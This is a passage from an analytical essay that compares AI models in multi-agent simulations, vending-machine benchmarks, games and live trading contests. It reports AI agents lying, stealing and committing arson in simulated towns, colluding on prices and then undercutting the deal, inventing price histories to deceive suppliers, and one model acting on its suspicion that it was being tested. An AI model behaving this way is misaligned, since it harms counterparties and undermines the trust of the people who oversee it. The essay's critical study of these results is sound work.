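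Claude's lead over the other towns is less certain than the deceptions themselves. One lie sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flagged messages came from about six episodes. Claude's town also had ten living agents for the whole run. It averaged 1.2 confirmed deceptions a day, while Grok's town averaged about one a day before it collapsed. The classifier that searched the logs was a Gemini model, which may have missed more deceptions in Gemini's town than in the others.

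It is also unclear whether lying was against the rules. The company's announcement lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, but the paper defines these deceptions as acts that break no explicit rule. The warnings it reproduces from the prompts and tool descriptions cover only violence, theft and arson.

The classifier flagged 29 messages in Claude's town as deceptive, all from the tenth day on. A one-week test would have found no crimes and no lies, so this timing is the study's best evidence for running tests this long. It also weakens the researchers' suggestion that a town's course is largely visible within its first week, though that may still be true of crime and collapse.

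### A town designed for conflict

The essay *The World that deleted itself* objects that people treat a designed environment as neutral. The prompts support this objection. Every agent has an "influence" score to maintain, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation, along with hugging and flirting, as ways to raise it. The prompt then warns that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator agent is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods include physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can".

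A model that punches someone in this town may be inclined to violence or may be playing the part it was given, and the crime count is the same either way. Akkil and colleagues deliberately gave all four models the same criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The difference between 0 and 683 crimes therefore shows that the models responded differently to the same invitation, but not how often either model would do harm without one.

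### Did Claude learn crime from its neighbours?

Emergence AI's boldest conclusion is that a safe model can pick up unsafe habits from others. The company bases this on its Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town but some in the mixed town. In an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil adds that both hugs and crimes tended to spread from one agent to the next.

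For Claude, the evidence consists of three acts by one agent. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and burned the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were the only rule violations among the 8,168 actions that Kade and the other Claude agent took. Kade may have adopted its neighbours' norms, but it may also have been ready to retaliate from the start. Claude's own town had no arsonist, so nothing there tested whether its agents would retaliate.

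The Grok agents' violation rate changed far more, falling from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but the roles Grok played also changed. In its own town, Grok also played Flora and the conflict mediator, who were both involved in fights or thefts on the first day. Gemini played those two roles in the mixed town. A fair comparison would look at Grok in the same roles in both towns.

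Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, found in the company's announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

### One run per town

Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the overall outcome was consistent, although the numbers varied. It published figures from only one run of each town, without the range across runs. The ten agents in a town aren't independent observations, particularly if behaviour spreads between them, so each model effectively has a sample of one. Akkil and colleagues accept this and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

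Even within one run, the crime total differs by source. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, including at least one threat, which isn't supposed to count as a crime. The classifier flagged 600 acts, but it also counted attempts, lies and mentions of past crimes.

The daily figures also fit poorly with the company's claim that agent societies reach sudden tipping points. In Grok's town, the classifier flagged 51, 93, 100, 71 and 84 acts on the first five dates, which looks like steady disorder, and the agents were punching one another within hours of the start. alphai.cz (2026), however, describes the town as fairly calm for two days before crime rose exponentially on the third.

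The company also has a commercial interest. It builds software for running agents and ends its announcement by arguing that autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". The five towns differed only in their models, so they provide no evidence on whether such an architecture would have helped.

More data would settle some of these doubts. Logs and prompts are promised in the paper, but in June Emergence AI still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon" on the project's page. It also announced a second season there with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. The first three are within about a point of one another on Epoch's index, so the new season should be a much better test of whether models with equal static scores build similar towns.

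### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 measures success more precisely. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating prices, ordering stock and dealing with complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over long periods, with difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

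In this version the model has no rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, ran three models through each in September. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports single-player figures averaged over six runs and Arena figures averaged over four games.

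| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol was well ahead in both and won three of the four Arena games. The other two models swapped places, but only $164 separated them in the Arena. Competition reduced every model's income but didn't clearly change their ranking.

An earlier Arena round in July had a different winner. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, although Opus 5 had the higher single-player average. This reversal is also weak evidence, because the two leading models may be equally good alone. Their ranges overlap on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $9,619 ± $1,338. Some reports confused the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models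 collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), for example, gives Opus 5's single-player balance as if it had won the Arena.

Models with higher static scores sometimes earn more, but not always. GPT-6 Astra leads the September leaderboard with $15,515, while Claude Opus 4.7, about ten points lower on Epoch's index, made $10,937. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Opus 5.5 achieved some of the highest benchmark scores of any Anthropic model. It made about $1,900 less than the older Opus 5, but that difference is within Opus 5's margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that the benchmark gains didn't produce a visible gain in earnings.

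### The $2.15 agreement

The July round also shows conduct that the final balance doesn't record. The models knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they all had human pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

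In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) retells what followed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty or disqualification. Management replied only that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it took no action.

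Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, according to Vending Times, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These are totals, so a model that made more agreements had more chances to break one. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is also an odd measure of bad conduct, because customers gain from it and the agreement would be illegal in many real markets. Lying to rivals to set up the agreement is easier to judge.

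TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, because Anthropic's figure comes from its own tests, while the Arena rewards only making money and its management ignores complaints. A model can be more honest than its predecessors on average and still deceive rivals under those conditions.

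### Six Claude models, no steady trend

Andon Labs has tested one Claude model after another, which makes it possible to see whether conduct changes as the models improve.

| Model (2026) | Result alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | about $8,000 | formed a price cartel in the Arena |
| Opus 4.7, April | $10,937 | lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| Opus 4.8, May | much worse than Opus 4.7 | better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
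| Fable 5, June | – | partly back to the earlier behaviour |
| Opus 5, July | $11,182 | broke 11 agreements |
| Opus 5.5, September | $9,235 | no collusion, but lied to suppliers |

The account of the cartel comes from Futurism, and the judgements of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better terms and misled suppliers about what they had already agreed. Yet according to Franzen, it improved on recent Claude models on nearly every measure in Anthropic's audit of about 2,000 scenarios.

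Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was less capable at this kind of work, rather than because it was honest. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, another of Andon Labs' tests. GPT-5.5 is a counterexample to the idea that honest models earn less. It beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with "clean tactics", as Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

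The conduct column is much less reliable than the balances, because Andon Labs chose which emails to publish and doesn't report a rate of lies per negotiation. Its descriptions show that these models deceive suppliers in this game, but not whether Opus 5.5 is more or less honest than Opus 4.7.

### A model that knew the test

In November a stronger Claude model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only 12th because it suspected that it was in a test. Andon Labs found that this suspicion lasted throughout the year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model even recalled the paper that describes the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

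Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, is only two points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, so Fable 5.2's poor result is unlikely to reflect a lack of general ability. Contamination usually raises an exam score, but here familiarity with the test may have lowered the result, because the model spent the year looking for traps. Its suspicion had some basis, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and unexpected refund requests. It is less clear whether suspicion caused the timid trading. Running the model again with a different description of the business would help to test this.

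### Grok 4.1 Fast in three settings

The model whose town died out in four days was also the clear winner of a fight to the last survivor. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes 30 games among eleven models on a two-dimensional map with weapons, cars and a shrinking safe zone. Jacky Liang, who ran the contest, works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models. The players were identified to one another only by letters. Between games, each model could edit a description of its own personality and a file of notes.

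Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games (43%), when an equal share would have been 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with five wins. It kept proposing alliances and telling other players where it was, a poor strategy when only one player can win. GPT-5.4 killed the most opponents (38) but won only twice.

Liang concludes that the usual benchmarks didn't predict the winner. The test was informal, and the company that ran it benefits when customers compare many models, so the post's emphasis on cost per win suits its business. Still, Grok's lead is too large to be luck. If the 30 games had been independent, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from about 27% to 61%. They weren't fully independent, because the models carried notes from one game to the next, so an early discovery could have helped Grok in many later games. The other models won too few games to be ranked. The difference between Sonnet's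 five wins and GPT-5.4's two could easily be chance, so the contest doesn't show that exam scores are useless for predicting the order below first place.

| Setting | Grok 4.1 Fast | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle royale, 30 games with 11 players | first, with 13 wins | 5 wins |
| Agent Island, five rounds of votes and a final | near the bottom of 49 | in the top 13 |
| Emergence World, 15 days | all ten agents dead in about 4 days | all ten alive |

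The details don't support explaining the table by an aggressive temperament that makes Grok win fights and ruin communities. GPT-5.4 was the deadliest player in the battle royale but rarely won, so being deadly wasn't what won games. In the mixed town, three Grok agents broke the rules only 10 times in 2,277 actions. The Grok town may have died out partly because its agents failed to recharge.

The settings reward different things. A player can win the battle royale without anyone's approval, while an Agent Island finalist has to persuade the jury. The town has no winner, and ten copies of one model can all succeed or all fail. The model versions may also differ, since Emergence AI used Grok without reasoning.

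Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonnet 4.6 rank in opposite orders in the battle royale and Agent Island, so no single ranking of the two, from an exam or a game, can be right for both. Someone choosing between them would need results from a setting like the one where the model will work. But Grok is an extreme case, and with dozens of models and many games, a few models will have results that look contradictory. Across all the models, Agent Island's ranking agrees closely with Epoch's index.

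## Experiments that change one condition at a time

Grok 4.1 Fast won the battle royale and came near the bottom of Agent Island, but those contests differ in rules, opponents, length and harness, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. An experiment can show this if it keeps the models and task the same and changes one condition. To explain why rankings diverge, the change must also affect some models more than others, because a change that lowered every model's score by ten points would leave the ranking the same.

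### A partner

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models solve small mazes alone and in pairs. Each maze was a 6×6 grid with walls in about 30% of its cells, and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. There were three versions of the task:

1. One model sees the whole maze, writes out a route and has a chance to check it.
2. One model sees two maps of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden, and has to combine them.
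3. Two copies of the model see one incomplete map each. They talk in ordinary language for up to 50 turns and have to agree on every move.

The first two versions are essentially static test questions. The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the route covers, from 0 for no progress to 1 for reaching the goal. Each model attempted 100 mazes in each version.

Half the models scored almost perfectly with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves, though the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini can both solve these mazes alone, but o3 scored 0.88 with a copy of itself and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, tended to drop the most.

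The conversations suggest why. In one, two copies of Grok 3 used the same coordinates for different cells, because one put the row first and the other the column. The coordinates of the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither copy noticed at first. o3 avoided this problem by opening with a full list of the cells it could see, an explicit coordinate system and a request for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini opened by describing the cells next to the start and asking what its partner could see there.

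The score also depends on which model speaks first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 copied its partner's style and planned one move at a time instead of sharing its map.

This led the researchers to a remedy they call relay inference, in which o3 sends the opening message and a copy of the weaker model then takes its place. The opening message substantially improved the scores of both weak models they tried, although o3 had seen only its own half of the maze and so couldn't give away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the weak models had talked for several turns.

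The choice of partner can also change how two models compare. The table shows scores and 95% margins for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 with different partners.

| Partner | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, speaking first | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, speaking second | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| Grok 3 mini, speaking first | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
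| Grok 3 mini, speaking second | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |

Sonnet 4 is slightly behind GPT-4.1 when each is paired with itself and well ahead when Gemini opens the conversation. The gap changes by 0.25, about twice its margin of error. Sonnet 4 seems to work well with a model that sets up the task clearly, but to be less good at setting it up itself.

However, the experiment changes more than the presence of a partner. A model working alone writes the whole route at once, while a pair must agree on seven or more moves one by one and could make an error at each. Some of the drop may therefore come from working step by step. To separate this effect from that of having a partner, Davidson and colleagues could pair each model with a simple program that truthfully reports any cell it is asked about.

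### A whole team

Larger teams have similar problems with communication. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent has its own skills and starting place and takes one action per round, and chat is its only way to learn what its teammates know. *AgentWorld* describes the tasks as lasting more than 50 rounds, but their round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38.

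| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of goals met | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 72% | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 63% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 63% | 44 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 44% | 8 |

Teams often met only some of a task's goals. Agents duplicated one another's work, strayed from their roles and lost track of shared plans. Gemini 3 Flash's most common communication error was repeating old or redundant information (38% of its errors). GPT-5 mini, one of the two strongest models in SocialGym, talked the most, and messages made up 26% of its actions in the tasks it failed. DeepSeek's agents first spoke in round 5 on average, while the other models' agents started in the first two rounds.

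Shu and colleagues also report that less than a third of the best model's actions contributed to success, but they count every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed, 61% of its actions contributed.

They then changed how Gemini 3 Flash's agents could communicate. The resulting percentages fit a set of about 35 tasks better than the full 100, so the best comparison is probably the normal team's 54% on a 35-task subset.

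| Team | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 54% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates | 60% |
| One agent has every role and item | 29% |
| No communication | 23% |
| No communication, but a shared plan written by people | 18% |

Removing communication more than halved the success rate, a drop too large to be luck. The other differences are harder to interpret. The coordinator's advantage was two more successes out of 35 tasks, and the plan's apparent harm was about two fewer. The single agent had a disadvantage unrelated to teamwork, because it took one action per round while even the smallest team took three.

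These experiments tested only Gemini 3 Flash, so they show that communication matters for that model but not whether it changes the ranking between models. The Werewolf experiment by He and colleagues tested several models. Removing discussion barely changed their ranking, although it narrowed the gaps between them.

### A rival

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 video games, two of which also let models play against each other. In one of these two, the fighting game Street Fighter III, a model's single-player score depends on how many computer-controlled opponents it beats. Eight models then fought one another, all using the same character. The winner was Minitron-8B, a small open model whose average place across the 12 single-player tests was only tenth.

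The single-player Street Fighter scores are too close and too noisy to establish a ranking, so they can't confirm the apparent reversal when a rival is added. Minitron-8B was already fifth of 15 without a rival, with 23 points out of 100, and the two leaders scored 33. One of those leaders, Llama 3.3 70B, had a standard deviation of 29 points between attempts. GPT-5 scored about 20, the same as people new to the game.

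The head-to-head ranking isn't reliable either, because each pair fought only one three-round match. Park and colleagues report that Minitron-8B consistently beat the other models. Suppose this means it won all seven of its matches. If all eight models were equally good, each would have a 1/2⁷, or 1/128, chance of winning all seven. Only one model can go unbeaten, so the chance that one of the eight would do so is 8/128, or about 6%.

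The contrast seems sharper in the other game, StarCraft II. Minitron-8B never beat the game's built-in AI and GPT-4o always did, yet the two had similar ratings when models played each other. However, those ratings come from just one game between each pair of the seven models. The single-player test also can't distinguish between models that always lose to the built-in AI, even if one would regularly beat another.

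Both single-player tests already include an opponent, so the experiment replaces a fixed program with another model. That could matter a great deal, because Shadarevian and colleagues found that models won more when they knew a program's strategy, and a model can change its strategy as it plays. Other players may also affect conduct. Claude agents that had committed no crimes in their own town committed some in a mixed one. But *Orak* has too few matches to show whether playing against other models changes the ranking.

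### A longer task

The best experiments on task length repeat a step that models find easy. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so a failure must come from looking up a number or adding it.

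In one experiment, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to complete a multi-turn task without reasoning before they answered. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and smaller models failed sooner. Most of these models would have scored the same on a single-step test, but the longer task separated them by size.

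Accuracy also fell during the task. If it had stayed constant, a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error would imply an accuracy of 0.5^(1/15), or 95.5%, on every turn, but the models' accuracy on the first turn was close to 100%.

Reasoning models lasted much longer. Sinha and colleagues gave these models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The earlier formula for task length, which assumes a constant error rate per step, converts each list length into that rate.

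| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied errors per step | Expected errors in 1,000 single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 1.9 |

All four models would score about 99.8% or more on a test of 1,000 single steps, and chance could easily rank them in the wrong order. Yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. This is the clearest experimental case of models that score nearly the same on a short test and very differently on a long one. The difference can be measured without a game, because a list of 2,000 words with a known total is a static question.

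In more realistic tasks, the mix of failures changes with length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthens tasks such as web browsing and database work by adding required steps or joining tasks together. Across more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models, poor planning and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. These categories are somewhat subjective, and human labellers agreed with one another at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

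*AgentWorld* also includes an experiment on length, but it varies the number of rounds allowed, not the length of the tasks. When Shu and colleagues cut the limit on a set of tasks from 50 rounds to 10, success fell from 54% to 37%.

### Earlier mistakes

Accuracy may fall during a task partly because models imitate their own errors. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

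*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40% of the runs that had no failed actions, but in only 7% of those where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks cause more errors, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and added one to three failed actions to the history, without changing the state of the house or the number of actions left. As a control, they added neutral text of the same length.

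| Turns added | Drop in success with failed actions | Drop with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 4.7 points | 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| 2 | 5.7 to 6.0 points | 3.0 to 3.8 points |
| 3 | 8.2 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 5.9 points |

The failures themselves therefore caused a drop of 2 to 4 points, and with three added turns, most of the total drop came from the extra text. The effect of the failures is small compared with the 33-point difference between the original runs, but it could build up over a long game.

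A mistake may also leave something in the world that needs fixing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The models got 51% of the next few entries right with a neutral note in the history, and 66% with a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, reduced the score from 50% to 44%.

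These two models were apparently misled about what remained to be done, which is different from copying a bad habit. Hiding mistakes might help with a running total, where the error exists only in the text. In a game, a bad move changes the board, so a harness that hides a player's past mistakes from it could make it play worse. Pakhomov and colleagues chose the errors and edits themselves, however, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

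How often models recover from mistakes matters too. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another, and later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps. Recovery was more common in the runs that *When to Intervene?* (2026) analysed, where agents corrected 57% of later errors. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60% of those in which they corrected every error, 18% of those in which they corrected some and 21% of those in which they corrected none. Easier tasks may account for part of that difference, since their errors are also easier to correct.

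Two models that score the same on a test of first answers could perform differently over many steps if one corrects more of its errors. Suppose both make an error on 1% of steps, but one corrects a fifth of its errors and the other three-fifths. If any uncorrected error is fatal, they fail on 0.8% and 0.4% of steps, respectively. Over 200 steps, the first succeeds 20% of the time (0.992^200) and the second 45% (0.996^200).

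### An announced end

The remaining experiment, by Teo, examines conduct in a public goods game. Four players each have 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Teo told some Qwen 2.5 models that the game would last a fixed number of rounds, and told others only how likely it was to continue after each round.

In theory, the difference matters. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 0.4 × 80, or 32. A player who keeps its tokens while the others contribute earns 20 + 0.4 × 60, or 44. Suppose the others then stop contributing for good, so everyone earns 20 per round. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, continued cooperation pays at least as well when

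32 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 44 + 20*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. With a known last round, this threat fails. Keeping the tokens is always best in the last round, so nobody can be punished there for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning works backwards to the start.

The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the end was uncertain. Smaller models, and versions without instruction training, gave about the same whether or not the end was uncertain. Even the model that reacted almost never gave less when Teo announced the last round. It seems to have responded to the general type of game without working backwards from the end. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games.

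One line in the prompt can therefore change how much some models cooperate but not others, which could change how models rank on behaviour. But this evidence comes from one model family, and the line changed the behaviour of only one model in it.

Teo also compared the large model's answers to a question with its behaviour in the game. When asked how much it would give if the others gave a certain amount, the model raised its answer by about half a token for each extra token from the others, much as people do. Yet its contributions, unlike people's, didn't fall during the game. This suggests that a static question about conduct may not predict how conduct develops. Another possible explanation is that the model played with copies of itself and, without a free-rider in the group, may have had little reason to give less.

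### Which causes have the best evidence

| Condition, strongest evidence first | Main weakness of the evidence | Could a static question test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A longer task | The clearest results come from one artificial task | Yes, with a long enough question |
| A partner | Pairs also had to work move by move | Partly |
| Earlier mistakes | The effect is small or depends on reasoning | Yes, with a prepared history |
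| An announced end | Only one model reacted | Yes, for a single choice |
| A live rival | One match per pair | No |

The experiment on task length comes first because it changes the number of steps while keeping the step itself the same, and because models that tie on one step perform clearly differently over many. The partner experiment covers more models and also finds large effects that vary between them, but it changes the format as well as the number of players.

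A static benchmark could test some of the skills a model needs to work with a partner. A tester could show the model half a maze, ask for an opening message and check whether the message defines its coordinates and shares the map. The tester could then add a scripted partner that makes the same mistakes with every model, to see which models notice. Neither test would measure how well Sonnet 4 works with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because that depends on how Gemini responds.

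Of these conditions, a live rival most requires other agents, and it has the weakest evidence. The eight Street Fighter models form 28 pairs, so playing 100 matches per pair would take 2,800 matches and reduce the margin of error on each pair's win rate to about 10 percentage points. With the same number of single-player attempts, researchers could tell whether Minitron-8B is really better against other models than against the computer.

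## Models acting in real markets, shops and shared projects

Minitron-8B beat the other models at Street Fighter but averaged only tenth place in single-player tests. More testing could confirm both results, but a buyer deciding which one to rely on would still need an outside criterion, a result that matters in its own right and comes from neither test. Similarly, an employer who uses a written exam and a group exercise can check which better predicts how well recruits do the job. For language models, the possible criteria so far are trading profits, deals struck for real people, and results from a few shops and shared projects.

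### Test scores and trading profits

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models each manage two portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided one portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large US companies, and used the other to bet on ten questions on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcome of events. The rank correlation between a model's LMArena score and its return was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket.

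With 21 models, the 95% intervals run from −0.39 to 0.47 and from −0.70 to 0.06, so the second figure doesn't establish that better models bet worse. LMArena scores also come from visitors' votes, not exam questions. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) still cites the study as showing that general benchmark scores don't predict trading.

In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared models' static benchmark scores with their trading results. They averaged each model's scores on MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 (a maths exam), SimpleQA (factual questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), then had the models trade US stocks with simulated money for seven weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.2 on the tests and gained 0.7%, and GPT-5 averaged 73.5 and lost 1.0%. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower test average and gained 14.2%, while the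 S&P 500 rose about 4.3%. The researchers call this a paradox, but they don't give a correlation coefficient and discuss only a few models.

Other contests have produced different winners. Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade for 17 days. All four US models lost money, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. GPT-5 lost the most, 59% according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and more than 62% according to Jiemian. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, staked real money on Kalshi, another exchange for bets on events. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a contest that mainly involved currencies.

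| Contest | Models | Length | Returns, worst to best | DeepSeek's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, US stocks | 21 | 50 trading days | +1.8% to +6.3% | 16th (V3.1) |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | 21 | 50 trading days | −57.6% to +20.5% | 6th (V3.1) |
| Alpha Arena | 6 | 17 days | about −60% to +22.3% | 2nd |
| Jiang and colleagues, US stocks | at least 4 | 7 weeks | −1.0% to +14.2% (returns given in the text) | 1st (V3) |
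| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | 6 | 57 days | −30.8% to −16.0% | – |
| HKU Business School, mainly currencies | 10 | 6 weeks | −15.1% to +9.9% | last (V3.2) |

DeepSeek's versions differ, and so do the markets, but a place that moves between first and last may also reflect luck.

### Why short trading records are mostly luck

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade three past periods of the US stock market, in 91 runs, to measure how much of their results was luck. Most of a portfolio's return comes from how much stock it holds and of what type. In a rising market, a model that keeps little cash will look skilled whatever it buys. Wang therefore subtracted the return from these exposures, leaving alpha, the part due to picking particular stocks. No run had an alpha clearly different from zero.

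A run lasted about a year, and its alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. Suppose a model's choices really do add 3 points a year. To show this at the usual threshold would take

(1.96 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 22 years

of trading. Over 50 trading days, a fifth of a year, luck of the same size would typically move a return by 7.2 × √0.2, or 3.2 points. In LiveTradeBench, the stock returns of the 21 models had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so luck could explain all the differences between them, even if their portfolios were steadier than those in Wang's runs.

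Noise this large also obscures any relationship between exam scores and returns. If 50-day returns have a reliability of 0.1, exam scores that correlate at 0.8 with real trading skill would correlate at about 0.25 with returns (0.8 × √0.1). An observed correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that the exam fails to measure trading skill.

A backtest replays past prices, so it can be repeated. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A live contest can't be repeated, but Prediction Arena's results can be split into two periods. After the first 34 days, Grok 4.20 led, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were last. Over the final 23 days, those last two lost the least of the six models, about 7% and 5%, while Grok 4.20 lost about 16%. They were still last after 57 days, but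 only because of their early losses. The rank correlation between the two periods is about −0.8. Six models are too few to establish that the order reverses, but there is no sign of a stable ranking.

The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month of the contest. Grok 4.1 Fast placed no bets there and came first with a return of zero, because the other five lost money.

Stronger models may have more skill than the mostly small and mid-sized ones Wang tested. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models write stock-picking programs using data from 2022 and 2023, then backtested the programs on Chinese shares. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the programs beat an equal investment in every share in 2024. If hardly any model can beat the market, skill makes as little difference to trading profit as it does to results in rock-paper-scissors.

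Trading also differs from the games in this field. Yu and colleagues assume that their models' trades are too small to move prices, so nobody responds to what a model does, unlike in Agent Island, where QSZX's rivals did. The agent's design may also matter more than the model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* reports that it did in another live contest, which tested four designs with five models.

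### Bargaining on behalf of colleagues

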